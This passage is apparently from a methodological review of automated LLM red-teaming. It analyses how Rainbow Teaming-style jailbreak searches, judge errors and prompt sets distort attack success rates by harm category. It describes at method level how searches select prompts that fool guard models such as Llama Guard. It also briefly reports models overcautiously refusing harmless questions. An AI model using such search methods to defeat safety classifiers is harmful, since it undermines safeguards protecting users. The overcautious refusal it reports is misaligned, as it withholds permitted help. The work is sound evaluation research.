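An overall ASR of 92 per cent is therefore not evidence that a model is equally weak in every category. Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B both have an overall ASR of 98 per cent, so their category rates have to be similar whatever the models are like. A tester would learn very little from the finished archives about which category is hardest to break in those two models.

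The cybersecurity search went all the way to the limit. Its automatic judge counted all 100 cells as successes for each of four target models, so every category of attack tactic was at 100 per cent and all four models looked the same. (Human experts put the success rates between 80 and 94 per cent.)

The search does not always even out success rates. Ruby Teaming, for example, failed ten times out of ten on child sexual exploitation. Attacks in a category where p is almost zero can keep failing throughout a long search, and when they do, that is better evidence about the model than a high success rate in the other categories.

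### Keeping only the best prompt

A new prompt enters a Rainbow Teaming archive only if it beats the stored one. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) made it possible to see how much difference this selection makes. Each iteration produces up to 20 rewrites, and a cell keeps every prompt whose reply a small Llama Guard 3 model scores above 0.6 for being unsafe. Dang, Ngo and Hy could then pick either the median or the highest-scoring prompt in each cell.

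They ran the search against four target models, starting from six sets of questions, and ran their own reimplementation of Rainbow Teaming. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts, one per cell, whose replies a larger Llama Guard 3 model classified as unsafe. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Target model | Reimplemented Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, median prompt | RainbowPlus, best prompt |
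|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 74% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6% | 75% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 82% | 92% |
| Ministral-8B | 59% | 92% | 96% |

The best prompts beat the median ones by 3 to 22 points in all 24 combinations of model and question set. These gaps probably understate the effect of selection, because even the median prompt had passed the 0.6 threshold.

Selection also makes the models look more alike. The spread among the four models' averages falls from 18 points with median prompts to 10 with the best prompts. Under the reimplemented Rainbow Teaming, the spread is 53 points and Gemma seems far safer than the rest, but under RainbowPlus Gemma does about as badly as Llama. The same can happen to risk categories, since a strong search brings all their success rates close to 100 per cent and leaves little room for differences.

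Dang and colleagues report success rates by category for one model, Ministral-8B, using all the prompts that RainbowPlus stored. The rates range from about 81 per cent for sexual content to 93 per cent for fraud and criminal planning, with no statistically significant variation between categories. They suggest that safety training may explain the slightly lower rate for sexual content, but they attribute the overall consistency to the search, which adapts its prompts to each cell. RainbowPlus picks each destination cell with equal probability, so it produced these similar rates without favouring weak cells.

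The storage threshold could produce much of the evenness by itself. The search stores only prompts that one Llama Guard model has already classified as successful, so the ASR among stored prompts mostly measures how often a larger Llama Guard model gives the same classification. A category in which ten prompts passed after 2,000 tries could have the same ASR as one in which nearly every try worked.

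In a shorter test on Llama 2 7B Chat, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the ASR from 66 to 94 per cent but reduced the number of stored prompts from 210 to 102. The ASR here must be a share of stored prompts, since storing fewer of them could not raise a rate per request. The number of successful prompts therefore fell from about 139 to 96.

The result also depends on which model chooses the prompts to keep. When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced their judge's comparisons with Llama Guard's score, the ASR rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search had found prompts that suited Llama Guard in particular. The program also replaced few prompts once the scores were near their maximum, whereas with comparisons it kept replacing them after the archive was full of successful ones.

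### The same method in another set-up

The 6 per cent for Gemma in the table includes an ASR of only 2.84 per cent when the reimplemented Rainbow Teaming started from the DangerousQA question set. The best prompts from RainbowPlus reached 89.04 per cent with the same starting set and target. A developer who had run only the reimplemented Rainbow Teaming would also have had a nearly flat profile, with almost no failures in any category.

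Dang and colleagues changed several things about Rainbow Teaming to fit it on a single graphics processor:

| | Samvelyan and colleagues | Dang and colleagues' reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| Mutator | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
| Judge during the search | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | The target model itself |
| Iterations | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| New prompts per iteration | 16 or 32 | 1, as they describe the method |

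If the reimplementation produced one prompt per iteration, it had about ten tries per cell, compared with several hundred in the original. Using the target as its own judge is also risky, because if the model rarely rates one of its own replies as more harmful than another, few new prompts will replace old ones and the search will hardly progress.

The missing minus sign may also have played a part. Dang and colleagues reprint the sampling rule as published and do not say what their program did. If it followed the printed formula, it would have put its effort into the cells that were already doing best. The target models also differed from those in the original study, and the results cannot show how much each of these differences contributed.

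Toh and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they attacked Llama 2-chat 7B, which Samvelyan and colleagues had also used. Their own version of Rainbow Teaming succeeded in about 54 per cent of its cells, compared with the 92 per cent that Samvelyan and colleagues reported. Their grid had one more risk category and their set-up differed in other ways, but the 38-point gap on the same model shows that versions of the same method can produce very different results.

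The ASR of an archive can still depend strongly on the target when the set-up stays the same. Samvelyan and colleagues repeated their search against Llama 2-chat 7B with a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message) that told it to be safe as well as helpful. The ASR fell from 92 to 51 per cent as judged by GPT-4, and from 95 to 74 per cent as judged by Llama Guard. The model also became overcautious and sometimes refused harmless questions. So the search does not bring every target's ASR close to 100 per cent, and comparing two targets under the same search can be informative as long as neither ASR is that high.

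### Searching for the worst case on purpose

Rainbow Teaming is meant to find the worst case in every cell, so it would be odd to criticise it for doing so. If it finds one prompt that gets real help with an illegal weapon, the model has that flaw, whether the search needed three tries or 3,000. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comparisons of success rates, not this use of red-teaming.

Counting the best of several tries can also be realistic. Samvelyan and colleagues justify their best-of-four counts on the grounds that users can ask again if they do not like an answer. Someone determined to misuse a model might ask hundreds of times, and would then probably succeed at least once whether a category has p = 0.20 or p = 0.01. A flat profile near 100 per cent describes that person's chances correctly.

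The difference between the categories still matters to a developer, because an attacker may have a limited number of tries. Suppose a company suspends an account after 20 failed attempts. An attacker would succeed before the suspension 99 per cent of the time in the easier category, but only 18 per cent in the harder one. The company might reasonably want to fix the easier category first, but it could not tell which one that is from an archive in which both cells hold a working attack.

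The worst case in an archive is also only the worst that the search found. Against GPT-4.1 Nano, RainbowPlus succeeded on 6.0 per cent of 400 fixed harmful requests, while AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated attack, succeeded on 20.5 per cent. Against GPT-4o Mini, RainbowPlus succeeded more often, at 29.0 per cent to AutoDAN-Turbo's 26.8.

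## How judge errors differ between risk categories

Judges make more mistakes in some risk categories than in others, so a per-category profile can show differences that the target model does not have, or hide real ones.

### The measured rate and the true rate

A judge can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Let α be the true success rate, meaning the share of all replies that really are harmful. The judge flags a fraction TPR of the harmful share α and a fraction FPR of the harmless share 1 − α, so on average

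measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare models. In their example, attacks on two models truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each model. The measured rates are still 46 and 60 per cent, because the judge makes different mistakes on each. (The figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for one model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other.)

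The same arithmetic works for risk categories, although the paper does not apply the formula to them. Suppose a judge flags too many replies about weapons as harmful and too few about misinformation, and a tester collects 1,000 replies in each category.

| | Weapons | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies (true rate) | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| FPR | 0.15 | 0.03 |
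| Harmful replies flagged | 95 | 210 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 135 | 21 |
| Measured rate | 23.0% | 23.1% |

The measured failure rates look similar across categories, although the model actually fails three times as often on misinformation. Reading the flagged replies would reveal part of the problem, because only 41 per cent of those about weapons are harmful, but it would not reveal the 90 harmful replies about misinformation that the judge missed.

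If the tester knows both error rates for a category, they can recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For weapons, this gives (0.23 − 0.15) ÷ (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.10.

### The same errors in every category

Even if a judge's TPR and FPR are the same in every category, its errors distort the profile by shrinking every gap between categories to TPR − FPR times its true size.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how tense and language affect safety, compared its judge with human experts on 270 replies. It reports a false positive rate of 3.7 per cent and a false negative rate of 9.6 per cent, but these are shares of all 270 replies. The judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that were harmful, was 94.4 per cent. Together, these figures imply about 195 harmful replies and 75 harmless ones, so the judge missed about 13 per cent of the harmful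 replies and flagged about 13 per cent of the harmless ones. With these error rates, the judge would flag 21 per cent of replies in a category where 10 per cent are harmful, and 79 per cent in a category where 90 per cent are harmful.

The paper treats its measured success rates as lower bounds. That fits the sample as a whole, where about 72 per cent of replies were harmful and the judge flagged 66 per cent. But the same judge would overstate the success rate in any category where fewer than 50 per cent of replies were actually harmful.

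The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, has the opposite problem. It caught 183 of 186 harmful replies but also flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones, which raised the measured success rate from 37 to 45 per cent. *SARSteer* attributes the false alarms to the judge reacting to the topic of a reply instead of its content. Such a judge would probably have different error rates in different categories, since a harmless reply about explosives contains more alarming words than a harmless reply about copyright.

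### Llama Guard's accuracy by category

Inan and colleagues published the first Llama Guard's accuracy for each of its six categories, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Llama Guard gives each text a probability of being unsafe, and the tester chooses the threshold above which a text counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts, which raises recall (the TPR), but usually reduces precision. AUPRC averages the precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing gives a score roughly equal to the share of harmful texts in the test set.

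The counts in the table cover all the annotated data, of which three quarters went into training and the rest into testing.

| Category | Prompts | Replies | AUPRC, prompts | AUPRC, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 4,292 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Violence and Hate | 1,750 | 1,909 | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 581 | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 347 | 0.692 | 0.787 |
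| Guns and Illegal Weapons | 166 | 222 | 0.798 | 0.716 |
| Suicide and Self-Harm | 89 | 96 | 0.842 | 0.943 |

The judge is not always more accurate on categories with more data. Self-harm has the fewest examples but the highest score on replies, and controlled substances scores higher than violence and hate with less than a third as many examples. The self-harm rule may be easier to apply than the others, since a reply to someone in distress breaks it unless the reply links to health resources. But the self-harm score is imprecise because it comes from only about 24 harmful replies in the test set.

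The scores are also hard to compare between categories. Random guessing would score about 0.31 for criminal planning and less than 0.01 for self-harm, because the test treats replies from all other categories as negatives, so Llama Guard's similar scores in these two categories are very different improvements over chance. A tester also cannot put an AUPRC into the formula for the measured rate, because AUPRC averages over all thresholds and the tester uses only one.

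### Newer guard models

Llama Guard 3, which supplies the harm scores in QDRT and RainbowPlus, is also more accurate in some categories than in others. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested its 8-billion-parameter version and four smaller classifiers on seven categories. Llama Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.384 to 0.775 across the categories. The stronger models reliably detected physical harm and sexual content, but all five did badly in the same three categories.

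The paper attributes the errors to the definitions of those three categories, because models of very different sizes failed in the same places. That inference is reasonable, and it suggests that a bigger judge would not help much. But some of the small classifiers may instead have copied a larger model's mistakes through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's labels.

Judge performance does not always differ much between categories. A guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) had F1 scores between 0.87 and 1.00 in every category of a public test set. However, the model had been adapted to that dataset, and it was classifying prompts. A red-teaming judge has to assess replies, often to strange prompts produced by a search.

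People also find some categories harder to judge than others. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 7,000 prompts and replies. For replies, the agreement score was 0.88 for unethical behaviour and 0.86 for violence, but 0.67 for jailbreaking. If people disagree about which replies belong in a category, a judge's error rate there depends on whose labels the tester uses.

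A judge may also recognise harm but assign it to the wrong category. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a project on image and text models, tested this on 3,900 harmful examples. Its guard model named the right category for 76.7 per cent of them, and GPT-5.4 for 73.3 per cent. The guard model was right about 259 of 293 examples of risky financial practices but only 60 of 114 examples of false beliefs. It also labelled 25 cases of fraud or deception as violations of personal property. In a search that stores prompts under the judge's most probable category, such mistakes would make the model under test look safer on fraud and weaker on property violations, without changing the total.

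### Eight evaluators on the same replies

In a comparison by Wan and colleagues, one evaluator made opposite mistakes in two risk categories. They tested eight evaluators on 2,080 replies from two attacks on two Llama models. One of the eight counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, three were classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. The 1,040 replies with human labels all came from one of the attacks, and 48 of them (4.6 per cent) were successes.

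All eight evaluators rejected 918 of these replies and accepted ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. The table shows the four evaluators that did not use GPT-4o.

| Evaluator | Harmful replies caught (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) | Measured ASR (share of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
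| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 13 of the 48 harmful replies, yet its measured rate is the closest to the human one because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Most of its misses were misinformation, for which it has no category (see the discussion of omitted categories). On one of the two models, Llama 3, it also flagged 34 replies that the human annotator counted as harmless. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons. The tool checks only the reply, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous without the question. A per-category profile based on this tool would greatly overstate the model's weakness on weapons and understate it on misinformation.

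The HarmBench classifier also often missed misinformation. It missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 involved requests for content such as fake news and fake reviews. A missing category cannot explain these errors, because the classifier checks whether a reply is a clear instance of the requested behaviour. Wan and colleagues describe a case in which it treated an absurd fake news story as parody.

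These errors also affected the comparison between the two target models. The HarmBench classifier put the success rate at 4.4 per cent for Llama 2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama 3, while OpenAI's tool put it at 3.5 and 7.7 per cent. The human labels gave similar rates for the two models, at 4.2 and 5.0 per cent.

The human labels are also limited because they come from one person, whose standard varied by type of harm. A reply about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps, even if the steps would not work, while fake news had to be plausible enough to cause harm. This is a sensible way to account for severity, but another annotator could draw the line elsewhere and get different true rates for the two categories.

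### Disagreement about what is harmful

Judges also disagree more about some categories because they apply different standards. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models whether GPT-4o-mini's replies to two groups of requests were safe. The first group concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The second asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people.

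For the English replies, the judges agreed 92 per cent of the time on violence and 74 per cent on advice. Raw agreement overstates the second result, because if each judge marked 85 per cent of replies as safe at random, any two would still agree about 75 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the level expected by chance. It was 0.60 for violence and −0.04 for advice, so the judges agreed on advice no more than chance would predict.

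Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice replies as unsafe because a language model should not give such advice. GPT-4o-mini, judging its own replies, gave all of them the same verdict. Haiku's reading is close to Meta's rule for specialized advice, so it is not clearly a mistake. But a tester could report a very high or a very low success rate in that category depending on the judge they chose.

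The result for violence may make the judges look more reliable than they are. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or answered with standard disclaimers, and recognising a refusal is easier than deciding whether a partly helpful answer is harmful. The study had no human labels to test accuracy, and it included only 56 requests about violence, compared with 300 about advice and decisions.

Some judges give no verdict on certain replies. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, one judge's built-in safety filter blocked a disproportionate number of the cases that contained violations. Suppose 30 of 100 replies in a category are harmful and the judge does not rate 20 of those 30. If the tester drops the unrated replies, the measured rate falls from 30 per cent to 10 out of 80, or 12.5 per cent. The worst categories would probably lose the most replies.

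### Human checks of Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues also gave 100 of the replies to human annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 81 per cent of the time and Llama Guard 78 per cent. The annotators agreed with each other 83 per cent of the time, so the researchers concluded that both models were good substitutes for people.

The published figures support that conclusion better for GPT-4 than for Llama Guard. Llama Guard flagged 77 replies, the average annotator flagged 70, and they disagreed on 22. Llama Guard alone therefore flagged about 14.5 replies, and the annotator alone flagged about 7.5. This means Llama Guard flagged nearly half of the 30 replies that the average annotator considered harmless. The same calculation gives 25 per cent for GPT-4 and 28 per cent for a second human annotator.

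A sample with 30 harmless replies gives only rough error rates, and it cannot give separate ones for ten categories. If the false alarms were concentrated in two or three categories, the overall agreement could still be 78 per cent. Llama Guard would also report about five successes in a row of ten failed attacks if the replies resembled the harmless ones in this sample. (Plain refusals would probably cause far fewer false alarms.)

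The discrepancy was larger in the cybersecurity search, at least for two of the four targets:

| Target model | Automated judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 100% | 80% |

The automated judge's errors hid a difference of 12 to 14 points between the smaller and larger models. The judge used Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B in sequence, and its errors were largest on these same two models as targets. The judging models may have been bad at assessing their own replies, or larger models' replies may be harder to assess. The experts' overall rates do not show which attack tactics the judge got wrong. Twenty false alarms, for example, could be spread over all ten tactics or concentrated in two that never worked.

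### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

A search makes judge errors worse because it keeps whatever the judge flags. If a model never gives a harmful reply in some category and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200, the chance of at least one false success in 500 independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 92 per cent

A judge that looks very accurate on single replies can still fill a cell where no attack works. Searches that make more attempts in cells where attacks have been weak, as Rainbow Teaming does, create the most chances for this error in the categories where the model is safest.

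A search can also exploit the judge's errors, as Rainbow Teaming did when Llama Guard's score decided which prompts to keep. The prompts had a lower success rate when GPT-4 judged them, and Samvelyan and colleagues also found them worse when they read them. If Llama Guard is easier to fool in some categories, the gain from exploiting it would be largest in those categories.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attack methods on four models, used the StrongREJECT judge to select replies that appeared harmful, and collected 6,642 human labels for them. Only 1,437 of the labels, or 22 per cent, were "harmful". (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a balanced selection of the replies, four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, were right only slightly more than half the time. Their accuracy varied by harm category, attack and model.

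These replies either were harmful or were ones that one judge had wrongly marked as harmful, so they are much harder to judge than a random sample. Judges would do far better on ordinary refusals, but a search stores replies like these. An accuracy of 54 per cent on a balanced set means the TPR is only 8 points higher than the FPR, so a true gap of 50 points between two categories would appear as a gap of 4 points.

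Using several judges did not solve the problem. For some harmful requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously about the replies but were mostly wrong.

### Judging one category at a time

Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard so that it can check a reply against a single category, which keeps a violent reply from counting as a success in the fraud category.

Llama Guard's developers changed its training examples to teach it to apply the categories listed in its instructions instead of a general idea of harm. In some examples, they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". For example, a text about making a bomb was "safe" if the instructions listed only sexual content and fraud.

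The method correctly handles replies that are harmful, but in a different category from the one being tested. It also lets a tester measure the TPR and FPR for each category, but it doesn't make those rates equal. It works less well when categories are similar. On OpenAI's test set, which uses a different list of categories, Llama Guard did not distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence.

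Rainbow Teaming uses Llama Guard as its judge and adds four category definitions that Llama Guard was not trained on. Inan and colleagues' accuracy figures do not cover these definitions. A difference between the fraud row and the self-harm row could therefore come from the judge being more accurate on one category than the other.

### Correcting a profile

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not restore the successes that the judge missed. In the example with weapons and misinformation, the corrected rates would be 9.5 and 21 per cent, while the true rates are 10 and 30 per cent. The correction works well for weapons, where the judge misses few successes, but gives too low a rate for misinformation because the judge misses more of them.

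A full correction requires both error rates for every category, so people have to label some of the replies that the judge did not flag. A tester needs roughly 200 harmless replies to estimate an FPR of about 0.15 to within 5 percentage points, and roughly 250 harmful replies to estimate a TPR of about 0.80 with the same precision. Llama Guard 4's 14 categories would therefore require about 6,300 labels, close to the number of labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In categories where the model rarely fails, it may be difficult to find 250 harmful replies.

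## What tests with fixed prompts show about vulnerability by harm type

A test with a fixed list of prompts involves no automated search for attacks, though the judge can still make errors. Every model gets the same prompts, usually with one try each, so no program can shift its effort between categories. Readers can also see how many prompts each category's success rate is based on.

The people who choose the prompts can still skew the profile. They decide how many prompts each category gets and how blatant the requests are, and they sometimes pick prompts because an earlier model failed on them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) catalogues ways that benchmarks can mislead people. It grew out of a list of problems that the MLCommons team had found in its own v0.5 benchmark.

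### Two studies of the same 520 requests

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests that researchers have used to test attacks since 2023. Two teams sorted the requests by type of harm and reached different conclusions about how much the type matters.

In *Harmful Prompt Laundering*, Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) tested six models from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't describe current models. They grouped the requests by keyword into eight categories, and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest of five harm scores. Most of the models had very high attack success rates (the share of requests for which the attack succeeded) for cybercrime and privacy violations. The rates were lower for violence, for illegal activities and substance abuse, and for public safety.

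The lower rates must come mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. The attack worked on 71 and 73 per cent of all requests to these models, so their rates could vary more by category. It worked on more than 95 per cent of requests to the other four. For GPT-4o, the rate was 98.84 per cent, which leaves six failures across eight categories.

Joo and colleagues think the models resisted more in some categories because the requests contained alarming words such as "suicide", "bomb" and "child". When they rewrote requests to be harmless but kept the alarming words, the models still refused some of them. The models answered nearly all of the harmless requests that had no such words. This is good evidence that the models overreacted to certain words, but weaker evidence that the words caused the differences between categories, because the rewritten requests were plain questions without the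 attack.

Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Paradox*, used the same 520 requests with a different attack, seven categories and mostly newer models:

| Target model | Overall ASR (share of 520 requests) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 99.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.7% |

They report that attacks had uniformly high success rates in all seven categories against every model except GPT-5, and conclude that the weakness is general. GPT-5 resisted better in nearly every category, but the success rate for malware attacks stayed comparatively high.

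The totals at the top of the table are so high that they leave little room for differences between categories. DeepSeek V3.2 refused or deflected only about four of 520 requests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are better evidence for a general weakness, because the attack failed more than 110 times on each, and those failures could have been spread very unevenly across categories. The result still applies to only one attack. The attack with the second-highest average in the study succeeded on only 30.4 per cent of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the categories might look quite different at that level.

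The two studies don't directly contradict each other. GPT-4o is the only model they both tested, and their category lists differ. Joo and colleagues include misinformation but not hate speech, and Hoang and colleagues do the opposite. Their "privacy" rates may also cover different requests.

### Eight requests about privacy

Hoang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the requests. It put 296 under illegal activity, 97 under hate speech, 44 each under malware and fraud, 16 under physical harm, 15 under economic harm and eight under privacy violation. More than half of the requests behind the overall ASR therefore fall into a single broad category. If a model went from failing on every privacy request to failing on none, its overall ASR would fall by only 1.5 points.

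The small categories are also imprecise. A common way to measure this is the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed one. If k of n attacks succeed and p = k/n, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For six successes in eight, this gives

(0.75 + 0.24 ± 0.38) ÷ 1.48, or about 41 to 93 per cent.

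The next table applies the formula to the AdvBench categories, supposing that three quarters of the attacks succeed in each.

| Category | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 222 of 296 | 70% to 80% |
| Malware, or fraud | 33 of 44 | 61% to 85% |
| Physical harm | 12 of 16 | 51% to 90% |
| Privacy violation | 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% |

Even eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true rate of 68 per cent. The true rates for privacy and illegal activity could therefore differ by 30 points when a chart shows both at its outer edge.

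The interval also depends on the eight requests being a random sample of everything people might ask about other people's private data, and AdvBench's requests were not chosen that way. If several of the eight are variations on one idea, the real uncertainty is larger.

### Prompts that break no policy

More prompts would not help if answering them does no harm. The 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined came from an earlier comparison of attacks. Its researchers had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in the political activities category, at over 80 per cent, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited such activities.

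Chouldechova and colleagues judged one of the ten political prompts a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A model that refused the clear violation and answered the other nine would have an ASR of 90 per cent, so the reported rate could come from a model that follows the policy quite well. The adult-content prompts had the same problem. They included questions about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work and how adult content creators manage their online presence.

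The models in that comparison are old, but the mistake is easy to repeat with new ones. A high ASR for adult content or politics is worth little until someone has read the prompts. (It doesn't show that the models are safe in those areas either, since the test hardly asked.)

### Results for newer models

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) gives one of the most detailed recent breakdowns by harm type. The benchmark updates a 2024 test that used AIR's 314 categories, and adds 21 risks from recent laws and guidelines, such as theft of model weights. Each of 14 models received 2,680 prompts. GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so higher scores are safer.

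GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 overall, but only because moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Their equal scores across categories therefore reflect the filters. Franco's attacks, described earlier, did get harmful answers from Opus 4.8, at rates that differed a lot between categories.

The table shows some of the categories for the other 12 models, several of which date from 2024 or 2025.

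| Category | Average of 12 models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.3 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decision-making | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Advice in heavily regulated industries | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Erotic content | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Political persuasion | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Fraud | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
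| Weapons | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Privacy violations | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Suicide and self-injury | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Hate speech | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Violent acts | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The scores in the two lowest rows probably reflect the taxonomy more than the models. Many of the laws and company policies behind AIR's list restrict specialised financial or medical advice and automated decisions about people, but models may not have been trained to refuse such requests. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the safest of the 12 models overall with a score of 0.89, complied with most requests for automated decisions.

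Some of the other rows rest on very few prompts. Each of AIR's fine categories has two English prompts, each translated into three other languages, for a total of eight replies. The misinformation row seems to come from just one such pair of prompts, because its scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, as expected when eight replies are marked in half points. The gap between 1.00 for Haiku and 0.00 for DeepSeek is large enough to be meaningful, but it is weak evidence for a claim about misinformation in general.

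The scores for child sexual abuse are consistent with 24 replies per model, to six prompts and their translations. Six of the 12 models have the same score, 0.83, or 20 points out of 24. They would all get this score if they answered only one prompt, the same one, in every language. If that happened, the first check should be whether the prompt really asks for something harmful.

Naphade and colleagues also show how much the scores depend on the prompts. They ran the models on the 2024 prompts and the new ones, using English and the same judge for both sets. The new prompts lowered scores by 0.06 on average, but Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 0.91. Kimi K2 dropped from second place to seventh among the 12 models that the filters didn't protect.

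### When the order of harm types changes

A ranking of harm types based on an average over models can be wrong for a particular model. In the table above, Grok 4.3 is much safer than DeepSeek V3.2 on fraud and misinformation but less safe on hate speech and child sexual abuse.

*SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, has a clearer example. Of its nine harm categories, toxicity, ethics and hate had the lowest average unsafe rates across the models. But toxicity was the worst category for Qwen3.5-27B, with 8.33 per cent of replies unsafe, compared with 0.90 per cent overall. The published percentages fit a category of 72 prompts, so 8.33 per cent is about six replies, with a Wilson interval of roughly 4 to 17 per cent. Grok 4.1 gave unsafe replies to 27.60 per cent of the hate prompts, about twice GPT-4o's 13.57 per cent, although the two models had nearly the same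 overall unsafe rate.

Models can also differ more from each other on one type of harm than a typical model's results differ between types. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests only child safety, measured failure rates from 2.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4. Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 all failed on more than 30 per cent of the prompts.

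These rates would be hard to predict from AIR-BENCH Live, where child sexual abuse is one of the safest categories. A child safety test can include much less obvious situations than a request for sexual material, so models may do well on one such test and poorly on another without either being wrong.

### Scores from the developers

System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models, often include results by category. OpenAI reports the share of conversations in which the model's response stayed within the company's policies. The next table compares its launch card for GPT-5.5 Instant with a later document from August 2026 that also covers GPT-5.6 Sol.

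| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch card | GPT-5.5 Instant, August document | GPT-5.6 Sol, August document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.913 | 0.959 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.906 |
| Hate | 0.827 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.934 |
| Gore | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.765 |

Hate was one of GPT-5.5 Instant's weakest categories in the launch card but is its strongest in the August document, with a perfect score. The August score is 17 points higher, even though it is for the model before its May and June updates. This difference shows why readers need OpenAI's warning that its policies, graders and test sets change, so scores should generally not be compared across system cards.

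The test sets also seem small. The August scores for extremism and hate are consistent with sets of about 53 and 57 conversations, which would mean GPT-5.6 Sol failed five times on extremism and once on hate. That gap could easily be chance. The gore score is lower by a wider margin, and gore is also the weakest category for GPT-5.5 Instant in both documents.

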